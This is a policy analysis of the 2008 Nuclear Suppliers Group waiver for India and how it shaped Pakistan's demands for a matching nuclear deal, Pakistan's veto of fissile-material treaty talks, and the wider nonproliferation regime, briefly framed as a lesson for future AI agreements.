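# The India nuclear exception as a precedent: its effects on Pakistan, China and the nonproliferation regime, and what they suggest for AI agreements

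## The rule, the exception for India, and how an exception becomes a precedent

The India nuclear exception is a September 2008 decision by the world's main exporters of nuclear technology to allow sales of reactors, fuel and related equipment to India. Their rules had barred most such sales because India has nuclear weapons, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and keeps part of its nuclear industry closed to international inspectors. The exporters exempted India by name and set no general conditions under which another country could qualify. Critics expected other states to demand or imitate the same treatment, and expected the treaty's members to conclude that they had gained nothing by keeping the rules. Governments that negotiate limits on artificial intelligence may one day face a similar choice over a capable state that will not sign, so the Indian case is relevant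 to them too.

### The treaty and its cut-off date

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text kept by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

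The bargain is between these two classes. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, to check that none of it goes into bombs. In exchange they keep the right to nuclear energy, and Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A country without weapons must meet its obligations immediately, while disarmament has no deadline. Access to technology is the benefit it can actually obtain, so it has reason to care about the terms on which countries outside the treaty get the same technology.

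India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off. It could therefore join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Indian governments also object in principle to the treaty's division of states into two classes. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) restated the position as a commitment to "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons". Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, long refused to sign unless India did. Israel, which has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, has also stayed out.

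Changing the date to let one of them in would be very hard. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. India instead got its exception through export rules, which a much smaller group of governments controls.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 1992 rule

Article III.2 of the treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspection and accounting. Exporters at first read this rule narrowly for buyers outside the treaty. The Zangger Committee, an informal body of exporting states that has interpreted the clause since the early 1970s, asks for safeguards only on the supplied items and the material that passes through them, according to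 its working paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A country could therefore accept inspection of an imported reactor while running a home-built one without it.

Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering all nuclear material and facilities in a country, including those it builds later. Full coverage matters because uranium is interchangeable. In *The U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Deal*, his testimony to the US Senate, former senior State Department official Robert Einhorn (2006) explained that India mined too little uranium to supply both its power stations and its weapons programme comfortably. If it could import fuel for the power stations, it could use its own uranium for weapons, and inspectors monitoring the imported fuel would find nothing wrong.

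The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made full-scope safeguards a condition of trade. Seven governments began the group in London in 1975, in response to India's test, and it had 45 members at the time of the exception. It now has 48, according to its own description, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group has no secretariat and no general budget. Members adopt its guidelines by consensus, but the guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its national legislation and decides on its own export licences. The security organisation NTI notes in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* that no formal mechanism exists to enforce compliance.

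This design lets any single member block a change to the rules. It also means that if a member reads the existing rules loosely and makes a sale the others dislike, they can protest, but the group has no power to stop it.

On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, the suppliers adopted the rule from which they later exempted India. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards Adopted by the Adherents to the Nuclear Suppliers* (1992) says that suppliers should not authorise the transfer of any item on their "trigger list" of specialised nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force. NPT members endorsed the same condition in 1995. Because the treaty classes India, Pakistan and Israel as non-nuclear-weapon states, the rule shut all three out of most of the legal market.

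It allowed two exceptions. Suppliers could still, in exceptional cases, make transfers they deemed essential for the safe operation of existing safeguarded facilities. The rule also did not apply to existing agreements and contracts, a practice called grandfathering. A later version of the guidelines from the IAEA specified that a country that joined after 3 April 1992 had to apply the rule only to agreements it made after joining. This became important once China joined in 2004.

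### What the 2008 waiver allowed and what India promised

The United States proposed the exception to carry out a civil nuclear cooperation plan that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had announced in July 2005. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the group, which includes China, adopted the exception by consensus on 6 September 2008. Under the group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), members may sell India trigger-list items and dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses) for peaceful purposes in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, although India has no full-scope safeguards agreement. The other guidelines still apply, including restraint in selling technology for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield bomb material. The 2011 revision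 of the guidelines, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011), tightened that restraint by requiring the buyer to have full-scope safeguards. Members must report approved trigger-list transfers to India at each annual meeting, and any member can call for consultations. Several governments wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon, but the text has no such clause. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* pointed out that one state could block a collective cut-off, because the group acts by consensus.

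In return, India offered seven commitments and actions, which the waiver describes as voluntary. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and declare the civil ones to the IAEA. It had already negotiated a safeguards agreement for them, and it would add an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would maintain effective export controls, follow the NSG's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material. Einhorn thought most of this repeated existing Indian policy. The separation plan was new. It placed 14 of 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards, but six of those were imports that India had to submit to inspection anyway, so the plan added eight. India alone would decide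 whether any reactor it built in future counted as civil or military.

### Four ways an exception can weaken the rules

The waiver did not amend the NPT. India remains a non-nuclear-weapon state by the treaty's definition, and since everything it buys goes to inspected facilities, sellers still meet the safeguards condition in Article III.2. One harm was direct, because imported fuel could free Indian uranium for weapons. The wider damage that critics feared depended on how other governments would react. Testimony and reports from 2005 and 2006 described most of the possible reactions, before anyone could know the outcome.

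A rival may demand the same treatment. Pakistan's legal position was the same as India's, since it too had nuclear weapons, was outside the treaty and lacked full-scope safeguards. An exception for one country by name gives others in that position nothing to work towards and good reason for resentment. If suppliers grant the demand, the rule covers one fewer country. If they refuse, they have to explain why two countries outside the treaty deserve different treatment. Einhorn asked how Washington could bend the rules for India "without opening the door to exceptions in less worthy cases". At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2005, the California congressman Adam Schiff raised the alternative of dealing with all the unrecognised nuclear powers together instead of making an exception for India. A country that was refused could also cite the suppliers' own stated aims,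 which include "a common, non-discriminatory standard for transfers", according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

The second danger is that other suppliers will follow the American example. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises the US Congress, reported a fear that the deal could prompt suppliers such as China to justify sales to countries outside the treaty, such as Pakistan. Barbara Lee, another member of the House, asked at the October hearing what would prevent France, Russia and China from making exceptions of their own. The NSG's rules are not enforced, so a supplier passes up a profitable sale partly because it expects its competitors to do the same and partly because it wants to avoid their protests. The United States had championed the rule, but once it had sought an exception for a country it wanted as a partner, other sellers could easily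 answer its protests by pointing to that exception.

Members of the treaty may also come to feel that their restraint went unrewarded. Many had to choose between nuclear weapons and nuclear trade, and chose trade. India would now have both or, in Einhorn's phrase, "have its cake and eat it too". This resentment is the hardest of the four effects to observe because it need not lead to any visible act. It could show up years later as lukewarm support for tougher inspections, or in the calculations of a government that is considering a weapon and expects Washington to forgive it eventually. The Arms Control Association cites a Reuters report from Vienna in which one diplomat responded to the waiver with "NPT RIP?". The remark is good evidence of the mood that day but little evidence of what any government did afterwards.

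Finally, aggrieved states can withhold their consent to new rules. Nonproliferation diplomacy relies heavily on consensus, both in the NSG and at the Review Conferences where NPT members review the treaty, normally every five years, so one government can block a proposal. While the Bush administration sought the exception for India, it was also asking the NSG to trade only with countries that had an Additional Protocol, and to ban enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries that had no such plants. Einhorn expected partners to resist tightening some rules for a government that wanted to loosen another. The suppliers did agree on stricter criteria for enrichment and reprocessing sales in 2011, though these fell short of the ban, so resentment over India did not stop every new restriction.

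The channels can reinforce one another. A country that fails to get an exception from the group has more reason to seek one from a single supplier, and each such sale gives members who kept the rules another grievance.

Supporters of the deal mostly accepted that the risk was real. Neil Joeck of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, told the House of Representatives that the critics' concerns were reasonable and deserved an answer. He replied that nonproliferation policy had always adapted to new circumstances, and that the deal gained an ally in controlling the spread of technology. He also argued that India had built its weapons despite the old restrictions, and that keeping those restrictions would leave all of its nuclear facilities uninspected. (This last claim was overstated, since India's imported reactors were subject to safeguards anyway.) In *Senate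 Report 109-288*, a US Senate committee wrote that it was "concerned about the precedent set by this action", but it still backed the legislation. The two sides disagreed about how large the effect would be, which nobody could measure in advance.

### Telling a precedent effect from a pretext

Governments often mention India when they defend their own nuclear conduct, and the mention proves little by itself. A precedent effect is a change in what other states demand, do or accept that would not have come about without the exception. If a state points to India to justify something it would have done anyway, the exception is a pretext. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

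1. Did the conduct begin after the exception?
2. Did the state cite the exception?
3. Did the state have sufficient other motives?
4. Did the outcome change?

For the first question, the period studied must begin in July 2005, when Bush and Singh announced their plan, because governments could react to the prospect of an exception three years before the NSG granted it. Conduct that began before then cannot be an effect of the exception, although a later increase in it might be.

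The second question is the easiest to answer and the least informative. Citing India has no drawback for a government, so governments that act for other reasons will cite it too. Silence is also ambiguous, because a supplier that is following the American example may prefer to claim that its sale complies with the rules. By openly citing a precedent, it would concede that the sale does not.

The third question matters most. A motive is sufficient if it would have produced the same conduct alone, and the best evidence for that is the same government doing the same thing before 2005. Einhorn applied this reasoning to Iran, saying that its interest in nuclear weapons long predated the India deal and had nothing to do with it, but that the deal gave Iranian officials a better argument to use at home and abroad. The fourth question is whether a better argument led to a sale, caused a negotiation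 to fail or helped a government escape pressure it would otherwise have faced.

The answers can conflict, as an early Russian sale shows. In 2005 Russia said that its NSG obligations prevented it from supplying fuel to India's reactors at Tarapur. By April 2006 it had sent a large shipment over the objections of most NSG members, which Einhorn thought highly unlikely to have happened without the US-India deal. The timing fits, and the outcome changed. But Russia did not cite the deal. It relied on the safety exception in the 1992 rule, as it had when it supplied Tarapur in 2001, also over other members' protests. Russia evidently wanted to sell long before Washington changed its policy. The deal probably made it diplomatically easier to sell again, which is a modest precedent effect on an existing practice.

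## Pakistan's demand for the same nuclear deal as India

Critics of the India deal expected a rival to ask for the same treatment, and Pakistan did so almost as soon as Bush and Singh announced their plan in July 2005. In *What a U.S.-Pakistan Nuclear Deal Could Mean for India*, Raja Mohan (2015), an Indian foreign-policy analyst, recalled that Pakistan opposed the deal while demanding one on identical terms. Pakistan kept up the demand for the next ten years, first under a military ruler and then under elected governments.

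### The requests, 2005 to 2010

General Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, raised the matter with Bush in Islamabad on 4 March 2006, two days after Bush had reached agreement with Singh in New Delhi. At their news conference, transcribed in the White House's *President Bush and President Musharraf of Pakistan Discuss Strengthened Relationship* (2006), a reporter asked whether Pakistan would get a civilian nuclear deal too. Bush replied that he had explained to Musharraf that Pakistan and India were "different countries with different needs and different histories". His staff told reporters that this was a diplomatic way of saying no, at least for the time being, according to AP's *Bush, Musharraf renew anti-terror alliance* (2006). Bush offered other help with energy by sending his energy secretary to Pakistan, and he accepted that the country needed to import natural gas.

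Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes in *Pakistan Presses Case for U.S. Nuclear Deal* that the United States and other leading suppliers rejected repeated approaches from Pakistan over the next few years. In May 2009 Pakistani officials announced that France would transfer civilian nuclear technology, but French officials said they had agreed only to cooperate on safety.

Pakistan made its most determined attempt to get a nuclear deal like India's in early 2010, when the Obama administration needed its help in Afghanistan. On 15 February its ambassador in Washington, Husain Haqqani, said that his government wanted such an agreement and that talks were under way, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Double Standards & Pakistan's Quest for Nuclear Power* (2010). President Asif Ali Zardari argued for nuclear power a month later, after meeting the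 US director of national intelligence. Pakistan also sent American officials a 56-page document before a high-level "strategic dialogue" in Washington on 24 and 25 March. Most of the document concerned military and economic aid, but it repeated the nuclear request.

American officials gave inconsistent replies. Anne Patterson, the US ambassador in Islamabad, said that the two governments were beginning to discuss nuclear energy and that Washington was starting to get past its proliferation concerns. A State Department spokesman said on 23 March that there had been no talks about a civilian nuclear deal. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told a Pakistani television channel that the United States would consider the request, but that the agreement with India had taken many years of dialogue. The Hindu called her statement that the request would be considered the clearest sign yet from Washington.

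At the opening session, Foreign Minister Shah Mahmood Qureshi asked for "non-discriminatory access to vital energy resources" without naming India, according to the U.S. State Department transcript, *Secretary of State Hillary Rodham Clinton and Pakistani Foreign Minister Makhdoom Shah* (2010). When an interviewer asked whether he wanted India's deal, he answered, "I am against discrimination," Arab News reported. The joint communiqué promised help with Pakistan's energy deficit but did not mention nuclear power. John Kerry and Richard Lugar, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called a nuclear deal with Pakistan premature.

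Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani said in April that Pakistan fully qualified for an agreement like India's. By October US officials were ruling out talks on one, according to press reports that Sharad Joshi of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collected.

### Electricity or equality

Pakistani officials nearly always began their case with the country's electricity shortage, which caused daily blackouts. The government planned to build 8,800 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, and an exemption on India's terms would have let it buy from any supplier instead of relying on China.

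They also wanted Washington to treat Pakistan as India's equal. For decades American governments had dealt with the two countries as a pair and tried to balance any favour to one with something for the other, a practice diplomats call hyphenation. The India deal broke with this practice, and Joshi thought Pakistan wanted it restored. He noted that Pakistan began asking for a nuclear agreement only after the United States had announced India's, and took this as a sign that Pakistan was responding more to the Indian deal than to the power cuts.

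The timing shows that the exception prompted the request, but not which motive was stronger, because a government that cared only about electricity would also have waited until an exemption looked obtainable. Pakistan's finances are better evidence. *A Normal Nuclear Pakistan* (Dalton and Krepon 2015) pointed out that the country could pay for nuclear power stations only on concessionary terms, which only China seemed willing to offer. Permission to buy French or American reactors would therefore have produced little electricity for many years. Nuclear power was also a slow remedy. Joshi, citing a 2011 analysis by Toby Dalton, Mark Hibbs and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that two more Chinese reactors would need at least six years to come into operation and would then cover a fifth of the electricity deficit.

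In March 2010 an aide to the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "We want the U.S. to recognize Pakistan's nuclear status," and asked for assurances that Washington would not undermine the weapons programme. He mentioned energy only after making these two requests. The army controls nuclear policy in Pakistan, so his order of priorities deserves more weight than the speeches of civilian ministers. The request for assurances also shows that recognition meant more than prestige. Many Pakistani officials suspected that the United States planned to seize their weapons, and a nuclear agreement would have amounted to a promise to leave the arsenal alone.

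A third explanation, which Joshi reports some analysts suspected, is that Pakistan never expected to get the deal and asked for it to extract more economic and military aid. The long list of aid requests in the 56-page document is consistent with this. But bargaining can explain only part of Pakistan's conduct, because it kept making the same demand when no aid package was under negotiation, and to governments that gave it little aid. Its refusal to consider terms less generous than India's, which became clear in 2015, is the strongest sign that it cared more about equal treatment than about electricity.

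### The Khan network and other grounds for refusal

The Indian news site Rediff took Bush's phrase "different histories" as an obvious reference to the two countries' nuclear records. Pakistan's included the worst known case of nuclear smuggling. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who helped set up its uranium enrichment programme in the 1970s, began offering the technology to foreign customers in the 1980s. After the government dismissed him in 2004, he confessed to supplying enrichment technology and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He had also passed weapon designs to Libya.

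Musharraf pardoned Khan, put him under house arrest and did not let international inspectors question him about the programmes he had supplied. Pakistani governments have always maintained that Khan acted alone, but nobody has established how much the state knew. Dalton and Krepon found the governments' claim more plausible for Libya, and perhaps Iran, than for North Korea, which provided missile technology in exchange.

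The Khan affair was still open in Washington in 2010, although Pakistan called it closed. Congress had made part of a new aid package conditional on information from the Pakistanis involved in the smuggling, or on direct access to them. Days before Qureshi's visit, the *Washington Post* published an account of notes in which Khan allegedly wrote that he had helped Iran and Iraq with his government's knowledge, though Khan disputed the account. Pakistani government lawyers promptly asked a court in Lahore for permission to investigate him. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suspected that the petition was mainly for an American audience. Within a week, the judge ruled that the government could decide for itself whether to investigate.

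Pakistan did reform its controls. It passed a strict export law in 2004, created an export control division in the foreign ministry and began vetting the staff of its nuclear programme. Dalton and Krepon thought these measures could prevent another leak, and the IAEA praised the reforms. Pakistan still did not get a deal, which suggests that Khan was not the only obstacle.

India had advantages that Pakistan could not acquire by improving its record. Foreign reactor builders saw India as a large market, and American strategists hoped it would help balance China, which was Pakistan's ally. Indian-Americans and US companies lobbied Congress for the India deal, and Pakistan had no comparable support. Many governments also regarded Pakistan's arsenal as more dangerous than India's, because Pakistan was prepared to use nuclear weapons first and tolerated militant groups whose attacks on India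 could start a war. Daniel Markey of the Council on Foreign Relations gave an India-style deal for Pakistan "zero chance" of passing either Congress or the NSG. Khan's smuggling gave American officials a principled reason to refuse, but they also had little to gain from agreeing.

Pakistani officials answer the charge about Khan by pointing to India's own record. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Standard (2026) reported that Pakistan's foreign ministry recalled that test in March 2026, when it objected to a new Canadian sale of uranium to India.

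The comparison between the two countries' records is partly fair. India used a civilian import to make a bomb, while Khan sold bomb technology to other countries, which did more to spread nuclear weapons. Dalton and Krepon count the lack of any such exports in India's favour. However, full-scope safeguards exist to stop a country from diverting its civilian nuclear industry to weapons, as India had done. The suppliers exempted India from the rule even though its 1974 test had led them to organise, and Pakistan could reasonably ask why its own offence still counted against it when India's no longer did.

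### The 2015 talks and the price of a deal

In a US–Pakistani working group on strategic stability and nonproliferation in 2015, Pakistan again asked for an agreement like India's and again got a noncommittal answer, according to Saira Bano. A joint statement that June did record American support for efforts to integrate Pakistan into the nonproliferation regime.

In October the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the two governments were exploring a bargain. The United States would help lift the restrictions on civilian nuclear trade with Pakistan, and Pakistan would limit its weapons and missiles to what it needed for defence against India. The Diplomat's *All Pakistan Wants Is the Same Nuclear Deal the US Gave India* names Peter Lavoy, a specialist on the Pakistani arsenal who was then on the National Security Council staff, as the leader of the American side. Washington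 particularly wanted Pakistan to give up its plans to deploy short-range nuclear weapons.

Pakistan's foreign ministry denied that any such deal was under discussion. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who was about to visit the White House, said he would never compromise on the nuclear programme. Obama's press secretary said the two leaders would probably discuss the subject but that a deal was unlikely that week, and none followed. In December, Carnegie's George Perkovich told a committee of the House of Representatives that the two governments were unlikely to agree on conditions, though he thought even a hypothetical discussion was worthwhile (Perkovich 2015, *Civil Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*).

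Neither government published the terms. The fullest public indication of what Americans might have asked for is the list that Dalton and Krepon published a few weeks before the Ignatius column. They wanted Pakistan to join the NSG eventually, and they agreed with its government that admission should depend on criteria. But they thought that India had given too little in return for its exception, and that admitting Pakistan on the same terms would weaken the rules further. So they proposed five steps, nearly all of which went beyond anything the suppliers had asked of India.

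| Proposed for Pakistan by Dalton and Krepon | What India accepted for its exception |
|---|---|
| Use nuclear weapons to deter only nuclear attack and major conventional war | No condition on when it might use nuclear weapons |
| Limit short-range nuclear weapons and keep them away from likely battlefields | No limit on any type of weapon |
| Stop blocking talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, and reduce or halt its own production | Support for the treaty, with production free to continue |
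| Separate civilian from military facilities | Separation, with eight large power reactors left outside inspection |
| Sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without waiting for India | A voluntary moratorium on tests, with no signature |

Separating the facilities would have been easy, since Pakistan's imported reactors were already under inspection. Dalton and Krepon suggested that Pakistan make the step more meaningful by opening enrichment plants to inspectors and using them to make reactor fuel for sale. Several other steps had conditions tied to India's actions. Pakistan could sign the test ban while reserving the right to test if India did, and could delay ratification until India ratified too. It could promise to store its Nasr missiles, which have a range of about 60 kilometres, at least 100 kilometres from the border in peacetime if India made a matching promise.

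The two authors argued that Pakistan would lose nothing it needed. It already had more than 100 warheads, enough to deter an invasion or a nuclear attack, and it was competing with India, whose economy was nine times the size of its own. If Pakistan took the steps first, India would have to match them to enter the NSG. On this view, Pakistan could do more to restrain India's nuclear weapons by accepting strict criteria than by building more of its own.

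### Why Pakistan would not accept stricter terms

The proposal had little chance in Pakistan, as the report acknowledged in a part titled "A Hard Sell". The most basic objection was that Pakistan wanted a deal to establish its equality with India, and extra conditions would put the inequality in writing. Brigadier Zahir Kazmi, an official of the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, rejected the approach: "It is the nonproliferation regime that must be normalized, not Pakistan." Pakistani officials also favoured criteria, but only if those for Pakistan were as lenient as India's.

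The conditions also directly affected Pakistan's security. Its army had developed the Nasr to stop a limited Indian invasion of the kind Indian officers had publicly discussed, and it saw nuclear weapons in general as a way to offset India's larger conventional forces. From that position, the proposal looked like a request for the weaker side to disarm first. Rizwan Asghar, a Pakistani commentator, argued in *Rethinking nuclear Pakistan* (Asghar, 2015) that the country's security needs ruled out open-ended support for nonproliferation goals. *A Pakistani's Response to A Normal Nuclear Pakistan*, published in South Asian Voices, also disputed the economic argument and denied that the armed forces were taking money from social programmes.

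Pakistan would also have had to accept limits on its weapons for an exemption it might never receive. American negotiators could promise to support one, but Congress and every member of the NSG would still have had to agree. Even with an exemption, Pakistan could have afforded few reactors. Meanwhile, China was building reactors in Pakistan without asking for any limits on Pakistan's weapons, so Pakistan could refuse an American offer and still expand its nuclear power.

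Dalton and Krepon accepted that many of the Pakistani questions were valid. They had themselves criticised India for keeping inspectors out of power reactors that supplied the public grid, and for negotiating an Additional Protocol that lacked several standard provisions. This made it awkward to ask more of Pakistan, but they justified doing so because most outsiders believed that Pakistan's weapons posed the greater danger.

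After India's exception, Pakistan would not accept stricter terms than India's, and Washington would not offer India's terms again. Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, thought there was little prospect of getting Pakistan to do anything on nuclear matters unless the United States treated it exactly as it treated India. American analysts who favoured a conditional deal ran into the same difficulty. The Pakistani press widely reported the cooperation they proposed but paid little attention to the conditions.

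### The demand in 2026

Pakistan applied to join the NSG in 2016 and has never withdrawn its complaint about unequal treatment, which it repeated after Canada and India announced a long-term uranium supply agreement on 2 March 2026. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Tahir Andrabi, called the agreement "yet another country-specific exception", according to Dawn's *India, Canada uranium pact represents 'country-specific exception' in civil nuclear cooperation* (2026). The government warned in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Spokesperson* (2026) that imported uranium would free India's own reserves for weapons, and called for a "non-discriminatory, criteria-based approach" to all states outside the NPT. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar also spoke by phone with his Canadian counterpart. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the uranium deal came up, although the official account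 of the call did not mention it.

In 2010, Haqqani and Gilani asked Washington for a bilateral agreement like India's. In the 2026 statement, Pakistan instead asked suppliers in general to adopt common rules. Either request, if granted, would give Pakistan the same trading rights as India.

Relations with Washington had meanwhile improved, and Pakistan had become an essential mediator between the United States and Iran (Kurlantzick, *How Pakistan Became the Iran War's Unlikely Peace Negotiator*, 2026). In 2010 Pakistani officials had hoped that their country's similar usefulness over Afghanistan would lead to a nuclear agreement. Mediating with Iran has not produced one either, although the United States has been signing nuclear agreements with other countries. In July 2026 it concluded one with Saudi Arabia that permits enrichment and reprocessing and does not require an Additional Protocol,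 according to Geo News' *US, Saudi Arabia reach landmark civil nuclear power deal* (2026). *Bangladesh, US sign pact on 'civilian nuclear cooperation'* (2026) reported that the United States signed such a pact with Bangladesh in September.

Both countries belong to the NPT and accept full-scope safeguards, so neither agreement needed an exemption from the suppliers' 1992 rule. The Saudi terms show that Washington will relax important nonproliferation conditions for a partner it values, but not that it would relax the full-scope safeguards requirement a second time.

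The evidence that the India deal prompted Pakistan's demand is strong. Pakistan began asking after July 2005, cited India constantly and insisted on India's terms even when other terms might have brought it nuclear trade. Its energy shortage would have led it to look for reactors anyway, but without the India deal it would have had no such agreement to demand parity with. The effect on American policy was much smaller. Patterson's remarks in 2010 and the talks in 2015 suggest that the India deal had made a Pakistani one thinkable, at least for some officials, but in twenty-one years no American administration has asked Congress or the NSG to approve one.

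## Pakistan's block on a treaty to end production of bomb material

Pakistan could not force Washington or the NSG to offer it India's terms, but it had a veto in the Conference on Disarmament, the 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties. Since 2009 it has used that veto to block talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, and its diplomats have repeatedly cited the India waiver as a reason.

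### The proposed treaty and the consensus rule

The fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Nearly all NPT members have already given up making bomb material, so the treaty would mainly affect the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and the countries that built weapons outside the NPT. The UN General Assembly called for negotiations in December 1993, with Pakistan's support.

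Governments disagreed from the start about whether the treaty should cover material that already existed. Under a ban on future production alone, a country with a large stock could go on making warheads from it, while a country with a small stock could never catch up. In 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon found a compromise, known as the Shannon mandate. It called for talks on a production ban but let governments bring up the issue of existing stocks once the talks began.

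The conference takes every decision by consensus, even on timetables and chairmen, and its programme of work expires each year, as the Arms Control Association's *Breakthrough and Breakdown at the Conference on Disarmament* explains. A member that opposes a negotiation can therefore block its start, obstruct the arrangements for it, or refuse to renew the programme in January. Talks on the cut-off treaty opened in late summer 1998 and lapsed within months.

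For the next ten years the conference could not agree on a programme. The Bush administration decided in 2004 that the treaty should have no verification, and other governments refused to discuss the treaty unless the conference also took up nuclear disarmament, weapons in space and guarantees against nuclear attack. The 2008 session, which ended in the month of the India waiver, also failed to agree on a programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference on Disarmament Comes Up Empty Again* (2008).

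### The agreement of May 2009 and its collapse

The Obama administration accepted verification again, and on 29 May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament adopted a programme of work, *CD/1864*. It set up one working group to negotiate the cut-off treaty on the basis of the Shannon mandate, and three others that would only discuss their subjects. Pakistan had been the main holdout for two years, but its chief demand had been the Shannon mandate, according to *Contemplating the proposed programme of work*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the conference. Pakistan joined the consensus eight months after the India waiver.

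Six days later Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, began to hedge. He said that nuclear cooperation agreements "in its neighbourhood" had upset the strategic balance, and that a treaty would be difficult until the balance was restored. UN Geneva's meeting summary, *States Begin to Define Way Forward on Programme of Work* (2009), called this an apparent warning.

The conference still had to choose chairmen and set a timetable. Pakistan asked for equal time for all four groups and for chairmen who rotated every few weeks. It also wanted to bar chairmen from permanent members of the Security Council, members of military alliances and countries outside the NPT. That would have ruled out most of the Western and Eastern European members, as well as Pakistan. China objected too, saying in June that "this melon is not ripe yet". In August the conference's president, Caroline Millar of Australia,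 thought she had an agreement, but on the morning of the planned decision Pakistan's delegation told her that its government had instructed it to reopen the text (UN Geneva, 2009). Pakistan's formal letter of 21 August, reproduced in Baeidi (2009), *Pakistan's position on Implementation of the Programme of Work*, again insisted on equal time. The session ended before negotiations started, and the programme expired.

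### Pakistan's case from 2010

In January 2010 Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, declared that it could not accept "selective and discriminatory measures" that perpetuated instability in the region, according to Arms Control Today's *Pakistan Raises New Issues at Stalled CD*. Akram set out the full argument in Geneva on 18 February. In the official summary, UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility* (2010), it runs roughly as follows:

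1. The waiver lets India import uranium for its power stations and use its own for weapons.
2. Inspections are not foolproof, so India might also secretly divert some of the imports.
3. India's advantage over Pakistan in bomb material will therefore grow.
4. A treaty that stopped only future production would make that advantage permanent.

Pakistan concluded that the treaty had to reduce existing stocks as well. Masood Khan, an earlier Pakistani ambassador, had explained in 2006 that countries would do this by moving weapons material to civilian use under inspection, on a fixed schedule, until their uninspected stocks were equal and as low as possible.

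Other delegations replied that Pakistan could make all these points in the negotiations. Germany's ambassador said the four-power talks on the status of Berlin would have failed if the parties had insisted on settling their objections first. Akram called this an invitation to enter a blind alley in the dark. He later told an interviewer that the major powers had said informally that they would exclude stocks and finish a treaty quickly on their own terms. His fear was reasonable, since India had also said, on the day the conference adopted its programme, that the treaty should deal with future production.

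The argument is weaker at its fourth step. If India's advantage is going to grow, Pakistan should want production to stop as early as possible, while the gap is still small. Interviewers pressed Akram on this in October 2011, in Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*. He answered that India could use its civilian industry to get round a treaty, and that Pakistan first needed to build up enough material for a deterrent it considered credible. The second answer is a reason to delay any ban on production, whether or not the treaty covers stocks.

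Krepon, in *Pakistan and the FMCT*, doubted that Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks. He pointed out that Pakistan would be very reluctant to reveal its own and that nobody in authority there would let foreign inspectors verify them. A treaty on stocks would also have to begin by verifying a halt in production, which Pakistan was resisting.

Pakistan added to its complaint as India's position improved. In January 2011 Akram said that President Obama's support for Indian membership of the NSG had "further strengthened" Pakistan's opposition, according to *Pakistan to block progress at the CD* (2011) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. In June 2014, according to IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), he said that the waiver had compounded an existing asymmetry, thereby accepting that the imbalance came before the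 waiver.

### Indian and Pakistani stockpiles

The best public estimates are in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In it, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the number of warheads as of January 2026. The figures for bomb material are for the beginning of 2025.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | about 190 | about 170 |
| Plutonium in weapons or available for them | 0.73 ± 0.17 tonnes | 0.62 ± 0.21 tonnes |
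| Highly enriched uranium | 6.1 ± 2.4 tonnes, thought to be for naval reactors | 5.5 ± 1.6 tonnes, for weapons |
| Uninspected plutonium from power reactors | 11 ± 6 tonnes | none listed |

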